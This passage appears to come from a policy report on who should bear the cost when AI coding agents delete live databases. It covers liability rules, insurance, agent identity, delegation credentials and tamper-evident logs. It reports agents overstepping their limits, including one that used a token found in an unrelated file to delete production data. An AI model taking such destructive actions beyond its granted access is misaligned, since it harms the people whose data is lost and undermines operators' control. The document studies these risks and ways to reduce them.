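| Model developer | Train the model to avoid destructive commands | $50 | Cuts the chance to 80% of what it was |

The narrow credential is expensive because each operator must work out what its own agent needs, whereas the other parties build their precautions once and spread the cost over many customers. The precautions' effects multiply, so with the vendor's, host's and developer's in place, the expected loss is $20,000 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.8, or $640. Those three precautions cost $550, which brings the social cost to $1,190.

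No other combination is cheaper. Leaving out the training would save $50 but add $160 to the expected loss. Leaving out the confirmation step would save $400 but add $960, and leaving out delayed deletion would save $100 but add $5,760. Adding the narrow credential would cost $2,000 and reduce the expected loss by only $320.

The operator's narrow credential would be worth paying for, even with the other precautions in place, if a deletion could cost third parties more than $6.25 million. It would also be worth paying for if it were easier to set up. Suppose the host redesigns its token page so that a narrow credential costs $100 and cuts the chance of a loss to 5%. The cheapest combination is then the credential and delayed deletion, with a social cost of $300. The operator's cost of taking care therefore depends partly on the host's design, which was Crane's complaint about Railway.

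The value of the confirmation step depends just as much on the assumptions. With delayed deletion and training already in place, a step that stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, would prevent about $218 of expected loss and would not be worth its $400 cost. An automated check that stopped 89%, as Anthropic's did, would prevent $1,424.

### The least-cost avoider

Early writers on the economics of accidents, notably the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, looked for the "least-cost avoider", the party that could avoid the accident at the lowest cost. Shavell points out their unstated assumption that either party could prevent the accident alone, so only one of them should take care.

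Nobody can do that in the example. Training is the cheapest precaution, but alone it leaves an expected loss of $16,000. Delayed deletion is the best single precaution, and the social cost is $2,100 when it is used alone. A court that named the host as the least-cost avoider and held no one else liable would still waste $910 a year for each operator.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, suggest that AI providers may be the least-cost avoiders, because users may be unable to tell whether an agent has a dangerous defect or to change how it works. This argument applies well to the training and the confirmation step but poorly to the credential, because only the operator can decide which credential to give its agent.

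Providers may resist bearing a risk they cannot quantify, so Gabison and Xian draw on the economist Ronald Coase to suggest that providers and users could divide the risk by contract. Legislators and courts would first have to make clear who bears the loss by default, because otherwise the parties would not know what they are bargaining over.

### How the parties respond to each rule

The results below assume that courts see every precaution, that everyone can pay, and that victims recover their whole loss at no legal cost. They also assume that no party makes a side contract to pay another to take a precaution or accept part of the loss.

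| Rule | Precautions taken | Social cost | Expected loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | None | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Operator strictly liable | Narrow credential | $12,000 | $0 |
| Host strictly liable | Delayed deletion | $2,100 | $0 |
| Loss split equally among the four parties | Delayed deletion and training | $1,750 | $0 |
| Negligence, with the standard set at the cheapest outcome | Confirmation step, delayed deletion and training | $1,190 | $640 |

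An operator that is strictly liable for everything buys the narrow credential, the most expensive precaution in the table, because spending $2,000 cuts its expected payments from $20,000 to $10,000. The other three companies pay nothing when data disappears, so they have no financial reason to act, and the cheaper precautions go unused.

An equal split does much better, but it doesn't give the vendor enough reason to build the confirmation step. With delayed deletion and training in place, that step would reduce the expected loss from $1,600 to $640. The vendor pays only a quarter of any loss, so it would gain $240 of the $960 saved, less than the $400 the step costs. The developer still trains its model, because training costs $50 and saves the developer $100, a quarter of the $400 loss it prevents. Delayed deletion costs so little that the host adopts it anyway.

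Economists call the vendor's problem moral hazard in teams. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied people who share what they produce together. Each does all of their own extra work but receives only part of the benefit, so each does too little. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof that no way of dividing the output fixes this if outsiders can see only the total. When output falls slightly, nobody knows who slacked, so deterring everyone requires cutting each member's pay by about the whole shortfall. In a team of four, total pay would then fall by about four times the shortfall. But if the team always shares exactly what it produces, total pay can fall only by the shortfall itself.

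The solution is to let the companies' payments add up to more than the loss. In the deletion example, each of the four companies would pay the full $1,000,000. The victims would receive $1,000,000 and the state would keep the rest. The vendor would gain the whole $960 from its confirmation step, so it would build it. Ordinary compensation does not work this way, because contribution claims divide one loss among the defendants. Rasmusen (1987) adds in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that such schemes do not generally produce the best result when team members dislike risk, as a small vendor facing ruin would.

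The proof also assumes that each member can adjust its effort by small amounts. The precautions in the example are all-or-nothing, so a well-chosen unequal split can work. If the vendor bore 50% of the loss, the developer 35% and the host 15%, each would find its precaution worthwhile and the social cost would be $1,190. But to choose such a split, a court would have to know what every precaution costs and how well it works. According to Shavell, an advantage of strict liability is that a court needs to know only the harm.

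A negligence rule avoids the problem of shares by making each careless party liable for the whole loss. If everyone else has met the standard and the vendor leaves out its confirmation step, the vendor can expect to pay $1,600 a year, so it spends the $400 on the step instead. The host would face $6,400 if it deleted data immediately, and the developer $800 if it skipped the training, so they comply too. The victims bear the remaining $640 from deletions that still happen, because no party was careless.

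A single company in all four roles would bear the whole loss and choose the cheapest combination under either rule. Amazon held three of the four roles in the Cost Explorer incident, as operator, tool vendor and host, yet it required a second person's approval only afterwards. One possible reason is that the engineers who set permissions do not personally bear the company's losses, whereas a company is treated in the model as a single decision-maker.

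### When courts see too little or ask too much

A court can set a standard only for care that it can observe. Shavell's example of care that is hard to observe is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. With an AI agent, it could be how carefully a programmer read a prompt, or perhaps how a developer chose the training data. If the court in the numerical example could not judge the training, the developer would skip it and the social cost would rise to $1,300. Strict liability gives a party a reason to take even hidden care, because the party pays for the harm whatever the court can observe.

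Companies can also influence what evidence a court sees. Yao accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence about the interaction is truly unavailable, but argues that missing evidence can't be treated as neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logging. A negligence rule that excused a vendor for lack of evidence would reward it for keeping poor logs.

The test for causation creates a similar gap. Because the training prevents only one deletion in five, a developer that skips it would win every negligence case and save the $50 that training costs. Shavell describes an alternative, proportional liability, under which a party pays for each loss in proportion to the probability that it caused the loss. If a careless developer paid a fifth of every loss, its expected payments would be $160, so it would train the model. The court would need a reliable estimate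 of the share of deletions that training prevents, which simulations might provide.

Excluding some losses from compensation can do as much damage as choosing the wrong rule. Suppose victims can recover only a fifth of their loss because the rest is pure economic loss. A vendor without a confirmation step then expects to pay $320 instead of $1,600, which is less than the $400 the step costs. The social cost under negligence rises to $1,750, the same as under the equal split. The vendor has the same incentive if the whole loss is recoverable but only one victim in five sues, which is plausible when each shop has lost $2,000. Shavell proposes correcting for victims who don't sue by multiplying the damages, here by five, so that the expected payment again matches the harm.

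Courts can also cause too much caution. A company that is unsure where the standard lies may take more care than is worthwhile, because falling slightly short could make it liable for everything. Suppose a court wrongly requires the narrow credential when it costs $500 and prevents only $320 of expected loss. An operator without one would expect to pay $640 for losses, so it buys the credential and society wastes $180 a year. At the original price of $2,000, the operator would ignore the requirement and pay for the losses instead. A standard that is far too high can therefore affect behaviour less than one that is slightly too high.

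With agents, too much caution may even increase the danger. A vendor worried about lawsuits could make its agent ask for confirmation before every command, even harmless ones. Operators might then turn the prompts off altogether, as developers did in Salomon and colleagues' account.

### Whether contracts can move the cost of care

The $12,000 result for operator liability depends heavily on the parties having no side contracts. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, modelled products such as guns and lawnmowers, whose users can injure other people. They found that holding only the user liable gives the best outcome if users can pay for the harm and can see how safe each product is. These users pay extra for safety features to avoid owing damages, and competing manufacturers supply those features.

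The operator in the example would choose a vendor with a confirmation step, a host with delayed deletion and a carefully trained model. If these suppliers passed on their costs, the operator would pay $550 in higher prices and $640 in expected damages. The social cost would be $1,190, the same as under negligence, but the victims would receive compensation.

How well this works depends on what the operator can see. With clear documentation, an operator can find out whether a host delays deletions, but it can hardly compare how often two models attempt a destructive command in its own systems. If operators can't recognise a safer product, a vendor that spends $400 on safety cannot charge for it and may lose customers to a cheaper rival.

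The shops have even less information than the operator. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) gives the example of diners who know only the average risk of food poisoning. They cannot reward the restaurant with the cleanest kitchen, so without liability no restaurant has a reason to pay for cleanliness. Similarly, a shop that does not know whether its booking company uses an agent cannot reward the company for using one carefully.

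Competition may also be weaker among model developers than Hay and Spier assume. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. The provider first invests in safety and then negotiates a fee with each firm. It may invest too little because the fees do not fully reward it for the benefit of that investment. Tsoy reports a similar result if the provider is liable for accidents. The model covers everyday failures, such as a chatbot's unqualified legal advice, and not catastrophes, but it suggests that bargaining could weaken the effect of a liability rule aimed at developers.

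Researchers disagree about whether mandatory minimum safety levels can backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general technology and another that adapts it. In this model, a badly targeted minimum can make the technology less safe, while a well-targeted one can improve safety and leave both companies better off. In Tsoy's model, minimum levels increase investment in safety and do not backfire, though strict ones reduce profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

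When users cannot pay for the harm they cause, Hay and Spier would generally make the manufacturer cover the shortfall. This can go wrong if users differ in how much harm they cause. In their example, a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 buyers, 99 cause no harm and value the product at $12.99, while one causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. None of them can pay damages. If the manufacturer must pay, it has to charge $13 to cover the average harm, one cent more than the harmless buyers will accept. They stop buying, the price rises to $310, and only the harmful buyer remains.

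A tool vendor can partly avoid this outcome because it knows more about its customers than a gunmaker does. It can usually tell whether a customer has switched off the confirmation prompts, and could charge that customer more. But it may not know which systems the customer's credentials give access to.

### Overuse of agents

Even if courts make no mistakes, negligence gives people too little reason to limit how often they do something risky. Shavell's 1980 article uses the example of driving. A driver who takes due care does not pay for the accidents that still happen, and so may go for a drive on a whim, even though every extra mile adds some risk for pedestrians. Under strict liability, the driver would have to pay for those accidents, and so would weigh the risk against the pleasure of the trip.

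In the deletion example, using an agent under negligence costs the operator $550 in higher prices, and strangers bear the remaining $640. If the agent is worth $1,000 a year to the operator, the operator will use it, even though it costs society $1,190 in total. Under strict liability, the operator would bear the full $1,190 and would not use the agent.

The alternative to the agent is often a programmer who also makes mistakes, but this argument treats that alternative as free of risk. If programmers working by hand would cause $900 of expected loss each year without being negligent, the agent is the safer choice. Strict liability for agents alone would still push the operator back to manual work, where it would not have to pay for blameless mistakes. To avoid that, the rule would have to treat a deletion the same way whether a person or an agent caused it.

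American courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability for ordinary use of agents. They generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as using explosives, and agents are already common. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that requiring the activity to be uncommon is an error, because the case for making people pay for the risks they create does not weaken when more people create them. Even without that requirement, a court would have to find that agents remain highly dangerous when operators use them carefully. That may be true of an agent with full access to a hospital's records, but it is hardly true of one that edits files in a sandbox.

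Strict liability can in turn make victims careless. A shop that expects full compensation has little reason to keep its own copy of its bookings. Courts can correct this through contributory negligence. They can't as easily correct how much a shop relies on a single online service, because that is a choice about the level of activity, not care. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm can lead both sides to choose the right level of activity, because each side would do so only if it bore the entire loss.

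### Strict operator liability with recourse upstream

Under a combined rule, the operator would pay the victims whether or not it was careless, and could then recover the money from any upstream company that failed to take reasonable care. In the example, a vendor without a confirmation step would expect to reimburse the operator $1,600 a year, so it would build the step for $400. The host and the developer would also meet the standard of care. The operator would bear the $640 cost that remains after everyone has taken care, and would count it when deciding whether to use an agent at all.

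This rule suits what each party knows. The shops know who supplied their booking software and would not have to find out which company's safeguard failed. The operator knows how valuable the data is, so an operator with $10 million at stake would buy the narrow credential without a court order. The operator also has contracts with its vendor and host, so it is better placed than the shops to argue about those companies' products.

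The main weakness is that those same contracts may cap the operator's claim against the vendor at a year's fees, which would make it worth little. With the $480 cap from the earlier booking-company example, a vendor that left out the confirmation step would face expected payments of about $8 a year, far less than the $400 the step costs. Recourse therefore works only if the law limits such caps or the operator can negotiate a higher one. The rule also depends on the operator being able to pay. An operator with only $100,000 to lose would face expected payments of $2,000 if nobody upstream took precautions, and would not spend $2,000 on a narrow credential that would only halve them.

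Legal costs also count against the rule. Shavell's survey cites estimates, none later than 2000, that delivering each dollar of compensation costs a dollar or more in legal and administrative expenses. At that rate, paying victims $640 a year would add at least $640 in expenses, bringing the social cost to about $1,830 before any claims upstream. Negligence would lead to lawsuits too, because courts make mistakes and victims cannot tell in advance who was careless. Only if it worked perfectly would everyone take care and nobody sue. There would probably be fewer lawsuits under negligence, but each would cost more because the parties would argue about care.

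The choice between negligence and the combined rule therefore depends on whether compensating victims and discouraging careless use of agents are worth the cost of more claims. Negligence may be the cheaper rule if the victims' losses are small and scattered. The case for the combined rule is stronger when one deletion can seriously harm people who had no way to protect themselves.

### Evidence on how people assign fault

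The findings of Shavell, Holmstrom, Hay and Spier, and Tsoy about incentives are mathematical results that hold if their assumptions are true. They do not measure how much safer a change in liability would make AI agents. In his survey, Shavell doubts that liability always has much effect. He suggests that lawsuits over car accidents may do little to make people drive safely, because drivers already fear injury and prosecution.

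Companies that sell agents and hosting have reputations to protect. Railway did not extend its deletion delay after the earlier complaint on its support forum, but it did so soon after Crane's public post, without a court order. The timing is consistent with publicity having prompted the change, though Railway may have had other reasons.

Any rule based on fault depends on how people divide the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 199 American mock jurors two of four short cases involving generative AI, one of which was about lost data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI could not legally be at fault, and divided the fault again.

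When participants first divided the blame, 36% assigned some to the AI system. When they had to reassign that blame, much of it went to the victim or the user rather than the company. This happened in 27% to 73% of the relevant answers, depending on how the researchers counted. If real juries behave the same way, a vendor that left out a safeguard would pay less than its share and have less reason to build one, and victims would recover less.

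Other results are more encouraging for fault-based rules. Participants' views on who had contributed to the harm, and who could and should have prevented it, reliably predicted which party they blamed more. Participants also rarely moved a party across a legal threshold after learning how much money depended on it. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, so that victims can still collect if a jury assigns too much fault to a user who cannot pay. The participants read brief descriptions online and did not deliberate together, so a real jury that had heard experts explain each safeguard might divide fault differently.

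## Insurance and parties who cannot pay

A small operator can owe far more in damages for one deletion than it can pay. Such a party is called judgment-proof, and its inability to pay affects how it behaves long before anyone sues.

Suppose the operator in the earlier deletion example is a software firm with $50,000 in assets. Its agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1,000,000 loss, which is $20,000 of expected harm. The firm can lose at most $50,000, so it expects to pay only $1,000 a year. The narrow credential, which costs $2,000 and halves the chance of a deletion, would prevent $10,000 of expected harm but save the firm only $500, so the firm does not buy it. If the deletion happens, the victims recover at most 5% of their losses.

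Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that parties who cannot pay for all the harm they cause also take up risky activities too readily, and that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a firm with limited assets expects to pay $1,000 in damages, and the law requires a $700 precaution that would halve the chance of a loss. Under strict liability, the firm would refuse the precaution because it saves only $500. Under negligence, a firm that takes the required care owes nothing, so the precaution saves it the full $1,000.

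Insurance could cover the shortfall, but the firm has little reason to buy it. A fair premium for full cover would be $20,000, and $19,000 of that would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear. Shavell found that even a firm that dislikes risk buys no cover if its assets are below a certain level. Some small firms buy cover anyway because a large customer requires it.

### Whether ordinary policies cover an authorised deletion

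Suppose the booking company has insurance, and its agent deletes the live database with a valid token. The company has to restore the data and loses income in the meantime, and the shops claim $600,000 from it. Wordings vary a great deal, but the usual business policies would probably apply as follows:

| Policy | What it usually requires | The company's own losses | The shops' claims |
|---|---|---|---|
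| General liability | Bodily injury or damage to physical property | Not covered | Almost certainly not covered |
| Cyber | A security breach or, in some policies, a system failure | Possibly covered, as a system failure | Usually not covered without a security or privacy breach |
| Technology errors and omissions | A mistake in a technology product or service | Usually not covered | Probably covered, unless the policy excludes AI |

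Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, calls general liability insurance a poor fit for purely financial losses from bad digital output. The standard American policy form also excludes electronic data from its definition of tangible property. General liability insurance matters more when an agent's mistake has physical results, for example if it erases a building's heating settings and the pipes freeze.

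Coverage under cyber policies is less clear. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), these policies are written for losses caused by an intruder, so they may not apply to a deletion like PocketOS's, which was made with valid credentials. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) suggests that insurers may still cover a conventional incident caused by an agent, such as a data breach or network interruption, but may treat a poor decision within the agent's authority differently.

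Some policies cover more than this commentary suggests. Beazley covers business interruption from a "system failure" as well as a security breach, and gives the example of a glitch that takes a retailer's sales systems offline. Coalition's specimen policy also covers both, with a $1,000,000 limit and a waiting period of eight hours, or one hour in an enhanced version. A deletion that stops a booking service for 30 hours looks like a system failure, though an insurer might argue that the system did what its operator approved.

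Coalition's specimen policy also covers "contingent" business interruption, which usually means an interruption at a supplier. A shop with such a policy might recover its lost sales from its own insurer without proving that anyone was careless.

Technology errors and omissions insurance best matches the shops' claims. The law firm Barclay Damon describes it as professional liability cover for mistakes in providing technology products or services. But a company outside the technology sector may not have it. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* also reports that some insurers now refuse to cover liability for AI output or exclude AI-related errors. Fenwick adds that cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim rather than on the technology. How the shops' lawyers describe the deletion could therefore affect which insurer pays, or whether any does.

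### Exclusions for AI

Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces them:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
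- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from separate policies for products and completed work.

The exclusions' definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, such as code, so it covers coding agents. The exclusions make little difference when an agent deletes a database, because general liability insurance would rarely have paid for that loss anyway. But they could leave the owner of the building with frozen pipes relying on an uninsured operator to pay for the damage.

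Vaughan reports that by April 2026 several large insurers, including Chubb and Travelers, had filed to adopt the exclusions, and that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the filings. These filings and approvals do not show how many policies contain the exclusions. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* explains that a filing lets an insurer add an exclusion at a later renewal, which could leave a customer with little time to find other cover.

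In late 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion that could matter more to software companies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an "absolute" AI exclusion for several types of policy, including errors and omissions. For the booking company, it could remove the cover most likely to pay the shops.

Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their existing policies apply to AI, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). But some are discussing exclusions, and some may classify a costly decision as a non-cyber event if the agent worked as designed. Many authorised deletions are decisions of this kind.

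A policy can also set a lower limit for AI claims. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that might pay only $500,000 on such a claim. The insurance broker Assured (2026) thinks the press has been too negative about these limits. Brokers have an interest in reassuring buyers, but the early examples Assured discusses concern stolen access to AI systems and regulatory fines, not deletions.

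### Insurance sold for AI failures

Specialist insurers now offer cover that does not require a security breach. Leung and colleagues report the coverage limits for AIUC and Armilla, and Vaughan reports Testudo's limit.

| Seller | Launched | Published limit | Advertised cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | April 2025 | $25 million | Model errors and agent failures |
| AIUC | July 2025 | $50 million | Harm from agents, including false output and leaked data |
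| Testudo | January 2026 | $9.25 million | Claims over generative AI output, such as copyright infringement or negligent misstatements |

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties its insurance to a standard called AIUC-1. By the company's own account, reported in Fortune (2025), auditors try to make an agent fail, leak data or act dangerously, and premiums reflect how safe the system is. There is little evidence of take-up, though AgentInsured, a website about this market, reports that the voice-generation company ElevenLabs became the first AIUC-1 policyholder in February 2026.

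The cover from Armilla and AIUC appears to fit a mistaken deletion best, but Zhu notes that Armilla's full policy wording is not readily available. A buyer would need to check whether "agent failure" includes an action the operator approved.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI risks with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a visible position, they offered cover in 52.7% of cases, excluded it in 19.7%, and were unclear in 27.5%. The researchers treat the share of offers as an upper limit because they relied on marketing material as well as formal filings. They also cite a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents, which found little connection between the risks insurers cover and those that occur. For example, seven products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy, but none of the incidents involved it.

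### When insurers make agents safer

An insurer that would have to pay the full $1,000,000 has an incentive to prevent the damage, unlike the firm with only $50,000, and can pass that incentive on through the premium. If the insurer can verify that the firm uses a narrow credential, the fair premium falls from $20,000 to $10,000, so a firm that needs full cover benefits from spending $2,000 on the credential. Zhu recommends basing premiums mainly on what an agent is permitted to do, such as modify production systems, and on controls such as approval steps and rollback.

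Insurers can also attach conditions. Ropes & Gray report that some require customers to disclose their use of AI and how they govern it. A customer with poor governance could then lose its cover, not just pay a higher premium.

These methods depend on what the insurer can observe. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) showed that insurance generally weakens the incentive to take care if insurers cannot see how careful their customers are. If the premium stays at $20,000 whatever the firm does, full cover removes even the $500 saving the credential offered before.

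An insurer can inspect a token's permissions or test a backup, but it cannot easily tell how closely a programmer reads confirmation prompts. An audit can also soon be out of date, because an operator can switch the prompts off the next day and the vendor may replace the model.

Scarce loss data makes it harder to price cover accurately. Leung and colleagues found no published loss records for any of the specialist products, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years. Zhu points out that cyber insurers also relied on scenarios and estimates until they had a long claims history. He warns that insurers will lose the data they need to improve their pricing if they record early AI claims under general headings such as "cyber".

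### One faulty update, many claims

Pricing each customer's risk accurately may not protect an insurer if many customers suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a one in 500 chance per year of a $600,000 loss. It can expect two claims a year and needs $1.2 million in premiums, before its own costs. If the losses are independent, it will face eight or more claims in only about one year in 900. But if all the operators use the same model, and a faulty update makes 10% of their agents delete a database, the insurer owes $60 million, or 50 years of premiums.

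An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's mistake, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Some insurers therefore exclude failures that affect many customers at once.

Leung and colleagues consider this the only truly new insurance problem they studied, and found no public product that covers it across many policyholders. Investors already take on some hurricane risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers after a defined event. A similar bond for AI would need an agreed trigger, but payouts triggered by a provider's outage or its withdrawal of a model may not match its customers' losses. A government could promise to cover losses above a threshold, though Leung and colleagues think this is unlikely before a major incident.

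Insurers can limit how many of their customers depend on the same model. They can also favour customers whose hosts delay deletions, because that safeguard still works when an update makes many agents fail at once.

### Compulsory insurance, funds and bonds

Governments could create a fund for victims, require operators to carry insurance, or require them to deposit money before they use agents on shared infrastructure.

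| Policy | Who would pay | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Operators or developers, through premiums | Insurers may not offer suitable cover, or may be unable to observe care |
| Compensation fund | Companies that sell or use agents, through a levy, or taxpayers | A flat levy does not reward care |
| Posted bond | Each operator, from its own money | Small operators cannot afford a useful amount |

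*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurance must be compulsory to solve the judgment-proof problem, because firms will not voluntarily insure against losses they would never have to pay. It cites evidence from environmental liability that the problem is real and that compulsory insurance can improve results.

Shavell's 2005 article shows why the required cover may need to be less than the full harm. Some people whose activity is worthwhile cannot afford the premium, and an unpaid repository maintainer could easily be one of them. A requirement could also shut out small operators altogether if insurers exclude the losses that operators are legally required to insure.

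*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) instead proposes requiring the developers of the most advanced models to carry insurance. Modeled on nuclear power, the proposal would give developers alone strict but limited liability to third parties for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Most database deletions fall far below that threshold, and applying the same rule to them would relieve operators of responsibility for the access they gave their agents.

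A compensation fund could pay when nobody was at fault or when nobody can identify the operator, as could easily have happened with MJ Rathbun. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) proposed a fund because it is uncertain who is liable for harm from AI. If 10,000 operators each had a one in 500 chance per year of causing a $600,000 loss, the fund would need $12 million a year, or $1,200 from each operator. Under a flat levy, an operator that restricts its agent would pay as much as one that gives its agent full access. The fund could charge careful operators less, but it would then need the same information an insurer does.

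A bond puts the operator's own money at risk, so it does not weaken the incentive to take care. Shavell finds that requiring operators to hold enough assets can therefore work better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe care. A bond would prove that an operator has those assets. But the $50,000 firm could post a bond covering at most 5% of a $1,000,000 loss, and requiring a $1,000,000 bond would exclude it entirely. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, suggests that agents without assets could stake their reputations as collateral in financial transactions. The risk of losing that reputation may deter an agent's owner, but the collateral would provide no money to compensate a shop.

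Compulsory insurance with a moderate limit looks like the most promising of these options for operators that hold many customers' data, because an insurer can check their tokens and backups. It depends on insurers agreeing to cover mistakes made with valid access, and many policies are still unclear about whether they do.

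## Rules and records proposed for agents

An insurer can inspect a token's permissions before anything goes wrong. After a deletion, insurers and courts depend on records kept at the time to establish five facts.

| What someone must prove | Record that would show it | Who usually holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted | An identifier for that running copy of the agent | Tool vendor or operator |
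| For whom it acted | A link between the agent and a person or company | Operator, and the host through the customer's account |
| What access it had | The credential and its permissions at that moment | Host |
| Which instruction it followed | The request and any standing instructions | Tool vendor or operator |
| Who approved the step | The approval settings, the text of the prompt and the answer | Tool vendor or operator |

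The host receives the command and the credential but not the programmer's request. The agent product has the request and the approval but may have no record of everything the credential allowed.

### How a shared credential hides the agent

Suppose three programmers at the booking company each run an agent, two from vendor A and one from vendor B. The agents share a token with an automated clean-up script. The host's log shows that this token was used to delete the live database at 14:05, but not which of the four programs sent the command.

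The shops may not need to know whose agent sent the command, because they can argue that the company was careless to share such a powerful token. The company needs to know if it wants to recover money from a vendor. If nothing else distinguishes the four programs, there is a 50% chance that one of vendor A's agents sent the command, and a civil claim requires more than 50%.

An agent's own logs, if they exist, could settle who is responsible for the damage. But a product may keep no log, or the operator may erase it, as the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun did by deleting the agent's machines.

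*AI Identity* (2026) connects the problem to OAuth 2.0, the common standard for letting an app into an account without giving it the password. OAuth is designed on the assumption that a human is in charge of each session. If a company uses it unchanged for agents, the agent may reuse the programmer's own token, in which case the host's log shows the programmer deleting the database. Otherwise, the company gives the agent a long-lived key with broad permissions, and the log may show only the company's key.

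A credential vault can help by storing the real tokens and giving each agent only a reference to the one it needs. An agent that searched the programmer's files would then find no token unless someone had left a copy there.

### Agent identifiers and the people behind them

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose systems outside the agent that would identify it, shape its interactions with others and help fix its mistakes. They compare training an agent to teaching people to drive, and these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras.

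The proposed identifiers apply to an agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, history, memory and tools. The model's name is not enough, because two copies of the same model can have different users and permissions. An identifier could also link to certificates showing, for example, which tools the agent can use and how much autonomy its operator has authorised.

A separate process, identity binding, checks the identity of a person or company that the law recognises, then links that identity to the agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues compare this to a car's licence plate and the registry behind it. The person or company need not be responsible for everything the agent does, but a victim would know whom to approach first.

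Many online accounts show only a pseudonym, which is why Shambaugh could not tell who ran MJ Rathbun. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the operator's real name and disclose it only to authorised parties, for example when someone takes legal action. This protects privacy better than attaching the name to everything the agent writes, and it is more reliable because people can remove such labels. However, the intermediary's list of who runs which agent would be valuable to thieves and governments.

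Agent identifiers are useful only if hosts recognise them, but rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, help even if only one company adopts them. Railway's 48-hour deletion delay, a simple example, protected customers without any agreement on how to identify agents.

### Signed delegation from a person to an agent

Identifying an agent's operator does not show what the operator allowed. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a credential that would let a host verify three things: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person gave it the necessary permissions. At the booking company, it could work as follows:

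1. The programmer logs in to the company's identity system, which confirms who they are.
2. The programmer issues a credential that names the agent, describes its properties and lists what it may do and where.
3. A digital signature links the credential to the programmer. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.
4. The agent presents the credential to the host, which checks the signature and refuses any command outside the permissions.
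5. The host keeps a record of the credential with the command.

The host normally doesn't see a written instruction such as "leave production alone". South and colleagues propose translating such instructions into precise access rules that people can inspect. With a correct translation, the host would reject a deletion that the token alone would have allowed. The company could find a mistranslation by inspecting the rule.

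Signed delegation alone would not have saved PocketOS's database. The agent used a token it found in an unrelated file, and it could have done so even if it also had a limited credential. Railway would have had to reject such tokens for deletions or limit what they could do.

A signature also does not show that the programmer understood the permissions or had the right to grant them, for example over records that the shops are entitled to keep.

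Delegation becomes harder to trace when agents pass work to other agents. The programmer's agent might pass the repair to a second agent, which asks a third to change the database. The host would need a chain of credentials leading back to the programmer, ideally with each credential granting no more permissions than the one before it. *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no production-ready standard lets every service along such a chain verify it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a format for these chains that extends a widely used login standard.

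*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that even good technical credentials cannot establish who is legally responsible for an agent or whether somebody validly granted its authority. It proposes an independent registry that ties each agent to a legal person, and machine-readable legal terms that software checks as the agent acts. These measures could help companies that deal with each other regularly. They would help less with anonymous operators, who have little reason to register unless hosts refuse to admit unregistered agents.

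### Logs that reveal later changes

A party that fears a lawsuit may want to edit its log. A tamper-evident log does not prevent this, but it makes the edit detectable. One common method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text changes. The software calculates the fingerprint of each entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

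hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, hₙ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. Suppose a log has 500 entries, and entry 212 shows that the product ran a deletion without asking. If the vendor changes that entry, the fingerprints from 212 to 500 no longer match. The vendor could recalculate all of them, so an outsider must hold a copy of a later fingerprint, such as number 300, to detect the change. The outsider doesn't need to see the entries, so they learn almost nothing about the customer's work.

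The method cannot detect events the product never recorded or entries that were false from the start. It also does not make the log less intrusive, since a full log may still contain source code, passwords the agent came across and the names of the shops' customers. Deleting the log early limits the risk of exposing this information but may destroy evidence needed for a later claim, because English law generally allows six years to sue for negligence.

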